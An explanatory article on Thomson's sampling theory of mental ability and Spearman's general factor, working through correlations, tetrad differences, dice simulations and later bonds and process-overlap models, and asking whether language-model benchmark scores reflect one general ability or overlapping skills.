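# Thomson's Sampling Model of Mental Ability and Overlapping Skills in Language Models

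## What do correlated test scores show?

Thomson's sampling model is a theory of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, proposed it in 1916 in answer to Charles Spearman, who had attributed the pattern to a single general ability. Thomson argued that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores on two tests correlate because their samples overlap. The debate has recently extended to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, and either explanation could apply to them. Both explanations start from a table of correlations between test scores.

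### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together across the same test-takers. It is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact step, 0 when they show no tendency to do so, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For example, if five pupils score 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 in vocabulary and, in the same order, 8, 6, 10, 14 and 12 in arithmetic, the average on both tests is 10. Multiplying each pupil's distances from the two averages and adding up the products gives 8 + 8 + 0 + 8 + 8 = 32. Dividing this by 40, the total if each pupil had scored the same on both tests, gives a correlation of 0.8.

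The coefficient describes only differences between test-takers, so it would still be 0.8 if every pupil gained five marks in arithmetic. It also depends on who sits the tests, and a third variable can create, hide or reverse a correlation. Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the paper that began the subject, reports a reversal. In one small group, people with finer senses appeared to be less intelligent (r = −0.25). Age affected the two measures in opposite directions, and when Spearman corrected for age and for measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. He took the reversal as a warning, though he thought the group was too small for the number to mean much.

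His main results came from a preparatory school for boys. He had their standing in four school subjects, adjusted for age, together with their rank in music and their scores on a test of telling two nearly identical tones apart. These are the correlations he observed:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
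| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. Spearman's evidence for it was thin, since the pitch figures rest on just 22 boys. But later studies report the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

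Spearman also noticed that the correlations in the table fall, with few exceptions, from left to right and from top to bottom, so a subject that correlates strongly with one of the others correlates strongly with all of them. Music correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling tones apart (0.40). He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share one "fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else a branch requires is specific to that branch. His wording allowed for several shared functions, but he did not fully pursue that possibility.

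### From a table of correlations to a general factor

That conclusion became known as the two-factor theory: every score has a general part, which the test shares with all the others, and a specific part, which it shares with none. To write it down, first put all tests on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The score on test 1 is then

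z₁ = λ₁g + s₁

Here g is the test-taker's standing on the general factor, on the same scale, and s₁ is the specific part. The loading of test 1, λ₁, is also its correlation with g. The theory assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another.

On this scale the correlation between two tests is just the average, over all test-takers, of the product of their two scores. Multiplying out z₁z₂ gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part multiplied by something it does not correlate with, and these average to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂g², and g² averages 1. So

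r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

If a single factor accounts for the correlations among a set of tests, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings on that factor. Six tests have fifteen correlations, so six loadings must reproduce all fifteen. Most tables of correlations don't satisfy this rule, which is why it is used to identify a single factor.

In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) gave an invented table of correlations that obeys the rule exactly. Its five tests are naming opposites, completing sentences, memory, discrimination and crossing out letters, with loadings of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively. Each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings, so completion and memory correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

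Anyone can check a table in this way without knowing the loadings. Take four tests and compute the tetrad difference:

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄

If one factor accounts for the correlations, both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ and the difference is zero. In the invented table, opposites, completion, discrimination and crossing out give 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.24 = 0. Spearman's real data for classics, French, English and mathematics fit less exactly, giving 0.83 × 0.64 − 0.78 × 0.67, or about 0.01. Pairing the same subjects differently (r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₄r₂₃) gives 0.06. Neither difference rules out a single factor, because correlations from any limited sample of pupils will contain some error. Spearman spent years working out how large a deviation chance alone would produce.

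He also proved the converse, that whenever all the tetrad differences in a table are zero, every score can be divided into a general and a specific part. The theorem does not show that the scores arose that way, so Thomson's alternative remains possible.

Some pairs of tests broke the rule from the beginning. Crossing out every *a* on a printed page and crossing out every *e* correlated more strongly than their loadings predicted, and so did marks in Latin grammar and Latin translation. Spearman answered that such tests are too alike, so their specific parts overlap. He counted tests as different enough as long as the tetrad differences vanished, which meant that the same criterion decided both whether the theory held and which tests were a fair trial of it. In his defence, the early exceptions were few and mostly obvious. But memory for syllables and memory for numbers also overlapped, which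 suggested a wider ability between the general and the specific.

Larger and more varied collections of tests then produced exceptions to the strict theory that were too large to be due to chance. According to *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007), nobody now seriously defends that theory. Its successors keep the general factor and add broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, to explain the remaining correlations.

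The methods that find such factors are called factor analysis. In the simplest version, a computer searches for the set of loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for, and the average of the squares is the share for the whole set of tests. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human intelligence tests.

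Finding a general factor in test scores is less of a discovery about minds than it sounds, because algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test loads positively whenever all the correlations in a table are positive. Shalizi showed how large such a factor can be in random data. He drew random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, generated matching scores for 1,000 imaginary test-takers, and ran a standard factor analysis. The loadings were 0.78, 0.28, 0.81, 1.00 and 0.67, and the factor accounted for 56% of the variance. Across a thousand random tables, the average was 47%. It dropped to 29% when he kept all the correlations below 0.5, so the share mostly depends on how strong the correlations are.

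If a single factor is enough to explain the correlations, the tetrad differences should be zero, and this condition is harder to meet than finding a general factor. For the first four of Shalizi's imaginary tests, the tetrad difference is 0.16, far from zero, even though the factor analysis found a respectable general factor. Reports of a general factor often extract one without showing that one factor is enough.

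### A summary or a cause

Even if the tetrad differences vanish and the general factor is large, two claims remain distinct. The first is that the factor summarises the scores, meaning that one number per test-taker recovers much of the information in the whole set of tests. The second is that this number measures a real ability that causes the scores to be high or low.

Shalizi extracted the leading factor from ten attributes of various car models, including price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower. It correlated positively with every attribute except fuel economy. The obvious name for this factor is size, and it summarizes the attributes well. But nobody thinks that a hidden property of the car causes both its price and its turning circle, or that a builder could raise the horsepower by making the car longer.

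Psychologists have several names for the distinction. Conway and colleagues call a factor reflective if it stands for a cause of test performance and formative if it is a consequence of that performance. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, the causal entity. Thomson could accept psychometric g while denying psychological g. Spearman was more careful on this point than his reputation suggests. He described g as "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and said that even a complete proof of its existence would give no indication of its nature, though he went on to propose that it was a kind of mental energy.

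The two claims predict different effects of an intervention. If g is a cause, whatever raises it will raise performance on every test that loads on it, roughly in proportion to the loadings. If g is only a summary of the scores, training for one test will improve others only where it changes something those tests also use, and g will change because the scores changed. Correlations collected from people without any intervention cannot show which claim is right.

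### Language models as test-takers

A language model is a computer program that has learned from examples to predict the next word in a sequence. It stores what it learns in its weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts. The largest models have billions, perhaps trillions, of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set of examples to improve it in one domain. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest.

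Developers and researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. The vocabulary of mental testing carries over, with the model as the test-taker and the benchmark as the test. A positive manifold means that models that score above average on one benchmark tend to do so on the others, and a factor analysis of the scores yields a general factor with a loading for each benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

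Models pass difficult examinations but fail at some basic tasks, a profile that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged". This profile is compatible with a positive manifold because correlations depend on how models score relative to one another. Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even if every model scores high on the first and near zero on the second.

Language models are a stranger population to test than schoolchildren. Each new model is meant to improve on the last, and models learn from much of the same internet text. Their developers also know the popular benchmarks and work towards them, as Krakauer points out. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that models differ enormously in size, that size predicts performance on most tasks, and that a general factor may therefore be little more than a stand-in for size.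 Spearman had the same problem with age. If seven-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds are tested together, their scores on almost all tests will correlate, whatever the structure of their abilities.

The structure matters in practice because useful and dangerous skills can be closely related. Systems that write working code can also help to write malware. Suppose developers want a model's skill at finding and repairing software flaws to advance ahead of its skill at exploiting them. If all of the model's skills rest on one ability, this is hard to do, because improving that ability improves both skills. If the skills rest on separate parts, developers can train one without changing the other, or remove the dangerous one without harming the rest. If the skills share some parts, the result depends on the pair. Training one will carry over to the other to the extent that both use whatever the training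 changed, so a developer who wants to hold one back has to find out what the two have in common.

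## How can overlapping abilities imitate a general factor?

Spearman thought he had ruled out any explanation without a general factor. His argument started from the steady fall of the correlations in his table of school data, a pattern he called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, the ratio between any two columns is constant, or equivalently, the tetrad differences are zero. Spearman reasoned that if there were only group factors, meaning abilities shared by some of the tests but not all, then tests with the same group factor would correlate strongly with one another and hardly at all with the rest. The table would then show separate blocks of high correlations instead of a steady fall.

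Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied that this holds only if the group factors never overlap. If tests a, b and c use one ability, and tests c, d and e use another, then test c belongs to both groups and the blocks overlap. With enough overlaps, he claimed, the table becomes a hierarchy even though no ability is used in every test.

### Ten tests made of dice

Thomson, who held a doctorate in physics (Deary, *An intelligent Scotland*, 2013), made his case with dice. He wanted "to avoid all psychological controversy", and with dice he also knew exactly what produced the correlations.

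Thomson built on an experiment by the biologist W. F. R. Weldon. The experimenter throws a handful of dice, half of them red, and writes down the total, then rethrows only the others and writes down the new total for all the dice. Over many pairs of throws, the two totals correlate at 0.5 because they share half of the dice. Thomson needed a formula for totals made from different numbers of dice.

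Suppose that one test uses n₁ dice and another uses n₂, with c dice in common, and that every die has the same variance v. Since the dice fall independently, the variances of the two totals are n₁v and n₂v. The covariance of the totals (the average product of their distances from their own averages) comes entirely from the common dice and equals cv. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

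r = cv / √(n₁v × n₂v) = c / √(n₁n₂)

The variance cancels out, so the formula also holds for coins or cards. In Weldon's case, n₁ and n₂ are equal and c is half of either, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

Thomson then designed two sets of ten imaginary tests. In the first set, 19 dice counted towards every test and served as a general factor. Each test also had dice of its own, for a total of between 20 and 1,500, and the resulting correlations formed a perfect hierarchy.

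The second set had no general factor. It used 145 dice, or "factors" as Thomson then called them, and 109 of these counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several of the ten tests. Most counted towards two, three or four, three counted towards five, and none counted towards more. Thomson suggested that die number 16, which counted towards tests a, b, d and l, might stand for visual memory.

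Tests d and e show how the correlations came about. Test d used 20 dice and test e used 21, and five dice counted towards both. The formula gives

r = 5 / √(20 × 21) = 5 / 20.49 = 0.244

In the set with the general factor, the same two tests correlate at 0.236. Over the whole table, the correlations in the two sets differ by an average of only 0.016. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would have to test more than a thousand people to have any hope of telling the sets apart.

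After calculating the expected correlations, Thomson and his students threw the dice to see what an experimenter would find in a real class. For each imaginary boy they threw the 36 shared dice, entered each result under every test that used it, threw the 109 other dice, and added up the ten test scores. Repeating this for 36 boys took 5,220 throws. Because the class was so small, the correlations only roughly matched the formula. Tests a and b correlated at 0.823, where the formula gives 0.867, and a few of the weakest pairs had slightly negative correlations.

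Thomson applied the check Spearman used at the time to this table. Spearman correlated pairs of columns, corrected the correlations for chance error, and took an average near 1 as the sign of a general factor. He counted only columns that varied enough to stand out from the error. Four pairs qualified, with corrected correlations of 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.11, an average of 1.04 (the correction can push a value above 1). A stricter version of the check gave 1.01, so the dice had a general factor by Spearman's rule under both versions.

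Thomson concluded from this only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors. He warned readers not to infer that general ability was a fiction, and called its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

### From a contrived arrangement to a random one

In a reply printed directly after the paper, Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps to give the desired result. Thomson conceded in a closing note that the arrangement was not random, but answered that this did not matter because the arrangement would still have passed Spearman's check.

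One carefully chosen arrangement proves that a hierarchy without a general factor is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one. Brown and Thomson describe Spearman's objection in *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), a 1920s textbook chapter reissued by Cambridge University Press. He thought it wildly improbable that the same special arrangement should have turned up in the work of many different experimenters. He expected that a random arrangement might give some hierarchical order, but never as much as real tests showed.

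In his first experiment, which he ran in 1914 and published in 1916, Thomson fixed beforehand which dice counted towards which test, so chance entered only when the dice fell. In November and December 1918, he let chance decide which dice counted as well. The random overlaps again produced hierarchical order, and Spearman's check again indicated a general factor that was not there.

In a paper for the Royal Society the following year, *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients*, Thomson set psychology aside after the opening paragraphs and treated hierarchical order as a general problem in probability. He came to think that it needed no special explanation. In 1920 he wrote that "hierarchical order is the natural order," as long as the causes of the correlations are numerous and complicated enough to count as random.

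Thomson had also found that Spearman's check was faulty. *Correlation*, Miner's 1920 survey of the field, reports an artificial table whose true degree of perfection was 0.59 but for which Spearman's formula gave 1.00. The rule for discarding columns happened to keep the ones that brought the average close to 1, and the formula treated some strongly related quantities as unrelated. These faults damaged Spearman's evidence, but they also somewhat weakened Thomson's own demonstrations, since a check that turns 0.59 into 1.00 is not hard to pass. The average gap of 0.016 between his two designs is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the check.

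Spearman returned to the complaint in an appendix to his 1927 book, in a section headed "Arbitrariness and Artificiality of Arrangement". In the next section, he argued that chance was compatible with his own theory. By then he had switched to tetrad differences, which raised the question of whether random overlap could make those vanish too.

### The sampling theory

Overlapping abilities can imitate a general factor, and the proof takes only a few lines. Thomson had named this hypothesis the Sampling Theory of Ability by 1920. Tredoux (2025), a critical history of the dispute, traces the theory's mature form to Thomson's books of 1950 and 1951, where he writes of bonds and the richness of a test.

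Imagine a pool of N bonds. Each varies from person to person, independently of the others and with the same variance, just as the dice did. A test of richness p₁ uses p₁N of them, drawn at random, and a test of richness p₂ uses p₂N. The second test draws without regard to the first, so on average it picks up a fraction p₂ of the bonds that the first test uses. The two tests therefore have p₁p₂N bonds in common on average, and the dice formula gives an expected correlation of

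r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

The size of the pool cancels, so the correlation between two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test. Spearman's theory identifies a single factor by this same rule. Each test's loading is the square root of its richness. For any four tests, the three products of correlations used in the tetrad differences all equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), so the differences are all zero.

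The dice formula also shows what the general factor represents under this model. If we add up all N bonds for each person and treat the total as one more test, test 1 shares all p₁N of its bonds with that total. The correlation between them is therefore p₁N / √(p₁N × N), or √p₁, which is the loading of test 1 on the general factor. So the factor that Spearman's method extracts is a person's total over the whole pool. This total exists and can be useful to know, but it is a sum of many small causes, none of which has to enter every test. (Critics reply that this makes the bonds just g in pieces.) Thomson said in 1950 that he would have no quarrel with factors if psychologists admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index.

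### Four tests from one pool

Take a pool of 1,000 bonds and four tests with richnesses of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. They use 640, 490, 360 and 250 bonds, and their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each correlation is the product of two loadings:

| Tests | Bonds in common, on average | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 313.6 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 230.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 160.0 | 0.40 |
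| 2 and 3 | 176.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 122.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 90.0 | 0.30 |

The six correlations can be paired off in three ways so that each pairing covers all four tests:

r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds enter all four tests (0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36 × 0.25 ≈ 0.028), but someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that one factor was enough to explain them, and that it accounted for 64% of the variance in test 1 and 25% in test 4. Each further test would reduce the number of bonds common to all the tests. Ten tests that each used half of the pool would share about one bond on average.

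These figures are averages over all possible draws, and any one draw will differ from them slightly. In a pool of 1,000, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 typically differs from 0.56 by about 0.014, and the correlation between tests 3 and 4 differs from 0.30 by about 0.022. In a pool of 100, the typical errors grow to 0.04 and 0.07, which is enough to move the tetrad differences noticeably away from zero. So the imitation is good only if the pool is large. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, proves more generally that as the number of bonds grows, nearly every random assignment of bonds to tests comes very close to the pattern of a single factor.

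He includes each bond in each test with a certain probability, so the number of bonds in a test varies a little, whereas Thomson originally drew a set number. Shalizi's notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that the two procedures give nearly the same results when the pool is large.

### When the pool is divided

The derivation depends on all tests drawing evenly from one pool. Suppose instead that the 1,000 bonds fall into two clusters of 500, one mostly useful for verbal tests and the other for spatial tests. There are two tests of each kind, and each test uses 400 bonds from its own cluster and 100 from the other.

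Two verbal tests each use 80% of the 500 verbal bonds and 20% of the 500 spatial ones, so on average they share 320 verbal bonds and 20 spatial bonds. Each test uses 500 bonds in total, so the correlation is 340/500, or 0.68. A spatial test uses the reverse proportions, so on average it shares 80 bonds of each kind with a verbal test, and the correlation is 160/500, or 0.32. If all four tests used 500 bonds drawn evenly from the whole pool, every correlation would be 0.50.

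With the tests numbered so that 1 and 2 are verbal and 3 and 4 are spatial, the products become

r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.462

r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.102

Two of the three tetrad differences are now 0.36, so one factor no longer accounts for the table. But all six correlations remain positive, so a factor analysis would still find a general factor. This resembles later theories that added broad abilities to Spearman's theory. If each test drew only on its own cluster, the correlations between the two kinds of test would fall to zero, and the table would show the separate blocks that Spearman had expected from group factors.

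Shalizi generalises this result, showing that tests that add up random draws from several separate pools imitate a model with one factor per pool. Finding three factors in a set of scores therefore does not prove that there are three underlying abilities, just as finding one factor does not prove that g exists.

### A simulation with 2,766 abilities

Thomson had a room full of students throw 5,220 dice. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi ran a much larger version on a computer. He used eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence scale, and a pool of 500 abilities that any test could draw on. Each test drew between 1 and 500 of these at random, and also had between 1 and 500 specific abilities that no other test used. There were 2,766 abilities in total, all independent and equally variable. He gave them random values for 1,000 imaginary people, added up the scores, and included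 a little noise to represent measurement error.

Although only three of the 500 shared abilities entered all eleven tests, a standard factor analysis found a single factor that accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The usual test of whether one factor is enough gave a p-value of 0.709, which means that if a single factor had produced the scores, deviations at least this large would occur about 71% of the time.

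The dice formula predicts the loadings quite well. The first test used 478 shared abilities and 28 specific ones, 506 in all. Its correlation with the total of the shared pool should be 478 / √(506 × 500), or 0.95, and the factor analysis gave 0.955. The ninth test used 479 shared abilities, one more than the first, but it also used 403 specific ones, which weaken its correlation with the other tests. The formula predicts a loading of 0.72, and the observed loading was 0.708. A low loading can mean that a test uses little of the shared pool, or that it uses a lot of the pool along with many specific abilities.

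The 48% was higher than usual. When Shalizi repeated the procedure a thousand times with fresh draws, the factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average. In *Factor Models*, he tested how well a single factor fit the scores in 200 simulated samples of 50 people each. The test rejected a single factor about as often as it would have if one had produced the scores, so it has almost no power to detect that they came from hundreds of abilities.

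Shalizi did not offer the model as a serious account of how people think. Its biggest problem, he wrote, is that it makes g look too strong. The simulated scores easily pass the test for a single factor, which scores from real intelligence tests fail, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong for people.

### What the model assumes

The bonds have to be independent, meaning that a person who is strong in one bond is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. If every pair of bonds instead correlated at just 0.01, two tests that used 250 bonds each, with none in common, would correlate at about 0.72. Anything that raised all the bonds together, even slightly, could therefore produce a strong positive manifold without overlap.

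Spearman objected in 1927 that sampling leaves no room for differences between people. If each person has hundreds of independent bonds, the strong and weak ones largely cancel out. The total of 640 dice, for example, averages 2,240 and has a standard deviation of only 43. The pattern of correlations survives because correlations don't depend on the scale of the scores, but the imaginary people would all be very similar. Thomson answered that individuals might differ in the general quality of their bonds. Tredoux calls this hand-waving, and it is hard to reconcile with independence, since bonds that are all better in one person than in another are correlated.

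Thomson thought the assumption that all influences are equally important was a formality, because a large influence can always be divided into smaller parts until all the parts are equal. But this works only if tests can draw on the parts separately. If every test that uses one part must also use the rest, the influence is still a single large cause, and the tests that depend on it will correlate more strongly than random draws would produce.

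The model adds bond values to produce a score, so a test-taker can make up for a low value on one bond with a high value on another. Thomson wrote in 1916 that he did not "for one moment" suppose that psychological factors add up like dice. Miner reports that multiplying the elements instead of adding them would not change the results, provided that they combine in the same way in every test and vary equally.

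Conjunctive scoring, where a task is solved only if every bond it needs is present, changes the correlations considerably. Suppose that each of the abilities behind tests d and e is present in 90% of boys, independently, and that a boy passes a test only if he has all the abilities it uses. With the same five abilities in common, the correlation between passing one test and passing the other falls from 0.244 to 0.09. Tredoux similarly argues that hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, and that extra ability at one step doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

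Additive scoring in Thomson's version also assumes that a bond never lowers a score. The psychologist J. R. Thompson (not the theory's author, Thomson) pointed out in 1919 that some elements may help on one test and hinder on another. Miner explains that two tests can then share many elements and still show no correlation.

Finally, tests must draw their bonds at random and independently of one another. Tests of crossing out *a*'s and crossing out *e*'s do not, since the bonds used in one will nearly always be used in the other. Tredoux criticizes the assumption for a different reason. Thomson wrote that "the laws of probability alone" would push tetrad differences towards zero, but Tredoux replies that chance does this only if the theory first assumes a stock of bonds that can contribute to any test and gives each test its own richness.

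The two clusters support the first half of this criticism, because the draws within each cluster were still random, yet the tetrad differences did not vanish. Random drawing from one common pool produces the appearance of a single factor, and the common pool is a substantial assumption about the mind. The richnesses need less defending, because they determine how large the correlations are, but the tetrad differences vanish in expectation whatever the richnesses are.

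### What Thomson meant by a bond

Thomson deliberately left the meaning of "bond" open. In 1950 he described a bond as "some very simple aspect of the causal background" and said that different readers might identify it with different things. Some bonds might be inherited and others due to education. Two years later he listed genes, pieces of information, practised skills and "little habits of thought" among the many things that success in a test depends on. Deary notes that Thomson also used phrases such as "neural arcs", which suggest something in the brain, though he never committed to a physical interpretation.

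Thomson did not claim that the mind consists of separate atoms. He thought the causal background might be continuous, with different tests using larger or smaller stretches of it, and he expected that suitable mathematics could handle that case. He also did not claim that the joint effect of several bonds had to be the sum of their separate effects. His derivation assumed separate, additive bonds only to keep the arithmetic simple.

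Thomson's 1916 paper offered a counterexample but left open whether general ability exists. By the 1920s, he was arguing that sampling was the more likely explanation. He later wrote that the mind was a rich and "comparatively undifferentiated" complex of influences, and that dividing it into a few unitary factors misdescribed it.

Tredoux complains that such a loose definition could include almost anything. The same part of the brain, used twice in succession, could count as two bonds. Nobody can directly count the bonds in a human test either, so psychologists have had to estimate a test's richness from its correlations with other tests, even though richness is supposed to explain those correlations.

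## How have later versions changed Thomson's model?

Most psychologists eventually sided with Spearman, and by the 2000s they had largely forgotten Thomson's model. Discussion of it resumed after *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed a rival theory and repeated three objections to sampling from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. The first is that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, though one would expect a narrow test to use few bonds. The second is that some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. The third is that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing widely shared bonds should weaken everything a little.

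### The bonds model restated

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, defended the model and gave what Deary calls its first formal mathematical account. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, writes Bartholomew's version in one line:

t = Wa

Here t is the list of a person's test scores and a is the list of that person's bond values. W is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each test and a column for each bond. Suppose there are four bonds, and the rows for tests 1 and 2 are (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Someone with bond values of 2, −1, 0 and 1 then scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 on test 1 and −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 on test 2. The random part of the model is W, where each entry is 1 with a probability equal to the richness of the test. Thomson used this same model to derive correlations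 without a general factor.

Bartholomew and colleagues argued that Thomson's model could compete with Spearman's on equal terms, both statistically and as an account of the brain. They thought it unclear whether a third, rival theory had any advantage over either model.

The restated model also suggests replies to the three objections. A test's loading is the square root of its richness, and the model allows a test with narrow content to use many bonds. Two tests with a richness of 0.64 should correlate at 0.64 however different they look, and two with a richness of 0.25 should correlate at only 0.25. These replies are weak, however, because nobody can measure richness separately from the correlations.

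Brain damage is harder to explain. If an injury destroys a tenth of the pool at random, every test loses about a tenth of its bonds. An injury can remove one ability and spare the rest only if the bonds for that ability lie close together and few other tests use them, so the pool must have some structure. Some objections may not need an answer, though. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, repeated all three objections but doubted that the facts behind them were robust, and wrote that sampling theory "is not easily dismissed".

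McFarland objected instead that weights of 0 or 1 are unrealistic, because an ability may matter more for one test than for another and may even make performance on some tests worse. He simulated ten tests that all used the same eight independent abilities, with weights drawn at random from a continuous range. When an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the correlations between tests averaged zero. As he made each ability's effects more consistent across tests, the average rose to 0.19, then 0.43, then 0.72. At the most consistent setting, a common method of factor analysis found a single factor in 90 of 100 simulated tables. It never found all eight abilities at any setting. So a positive manifold can arise even if bonds sometimes lower scores, provided that each bond mostly works in the same direction.

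### Estimating a person's mental capacity

Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to fit the bonds model to real scores. They applied it to two data sets and released software for fitting it to others. By Thomson's derivation, such a fit can recover a test's richness, which is the square of its loading, but not the number of bonds in the pool, because the correlations give no information about that number.

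The paper also introduced a measure of individual ability, which it calls the "power" or mental capacity of the brain and describes as analogous to g but not equivalent to it. In a simplified case, where everyone has the same number of bonds and capacity is a person's total over the whole pool, the best estimate is a weighted sum of the test scores. The weight for test i is

wᵢ = [λᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²)] / [1 + Σⱼ λⱼ² / (1 − λⱼ²)]

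where λᵢ is the test's loading and Σⱼ stands for adding up the terms for all the tests. For four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14, so richer tests count for more. Someone who scores 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 standard deviations from the average has an estimated capacity of 0.56 standard deviations above it. Such estimates correlate with the true totals at 0.89. Spearman's model would give the same weights for estimating g, so in this simplified case the two theories assign a person the same number and disagree about what it measures.

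In the full model, people may have different numbers of bonds, and Conway and colleagues explain that those with more bonds have greater capacity. *Measuring mental capacity* notes that Spearman seems to have wrongly assumed everyone had the same number. This assumption is relevant to his objection that sampling leaves no room for differences between people.

But if the number of bonds varies between people, that number acts as a single cause of all the scores, which is close to what Spearman meant by g. Suppose the bonds are dice, people have 1,000 on average, and each test uses a fixed share of a person's dice. If everyone has exactly 1,000 dice, a test that uses 64% of them and a test that uses 25% correlate at 0.40. If the number varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation rises to 0.48, and with a standard deviation of 100 it rises to 0.96. The correlation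 rises because every die adds something to the score, so people with more dice tend to do better on every test.

The 2013 version can also handle scores that need more than one factor, by allowing the brain to make several "passes" through the test items. A second factor then describes another characteristic of the items, whereas in Spearman's approach it would be another dimension of ability.

### Process overlap theory

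Conway and colleagues criticize the bonds model because nobody has said what the bonds are in psychological terms, and because random draws from one pool don't produce broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fix both problems with process overlap theory, which they published in 2016.

Kovacs and Conway took their idea of the pool from research on working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person uses it. Some of its processes are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial material. Others are executive processes, which control the rest by keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions or switching between tasks. In process overlap theory, tests in every domain draw on executive processes, but only verbal tests draw on verbal processes and only spatial tests on spatial ones. Tests of fluid reasoning, which pose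 unfamiliar problems, draw most heavily on executive processes. No single process enters every item of every test, so they regard g as a result of the overlap and not as an ability.

They wrote the theory as an item response model, a formula for the probability that a given person answers a given question correctly:

P = ∏ₗ [exp(Sₗ) / (1 + exp(Sₗ))], where Sₗ = Σₘ aᵢₗ(Θₚₗₘ − bᵢₗ)

P is the probability that person p answers item i correctly. The item draws on several domains, numbered l, and ∏ₗ multiplies their brackets together. Within each domain, the item uses several processes, numbered m, and Σₘ adds up their contributions. Θₚₗₘ is the person's ability on process m in domain l. The difficulty bᵢₗ is how much ability the item requires in that domain, and the discrimination aᵢₗ is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

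Each bracket is the chance of meeting one domain's demands. For a single process with a discrimination of 1, that chance is 0.50 if ability equals difficulty, 0.88 if ability is 2 units higher and 0.12 if it is 2 units lower. The formula adds the processes within a domain, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But it multiplies the chances for different domains, so a low chance in any one of them keeps the product low.

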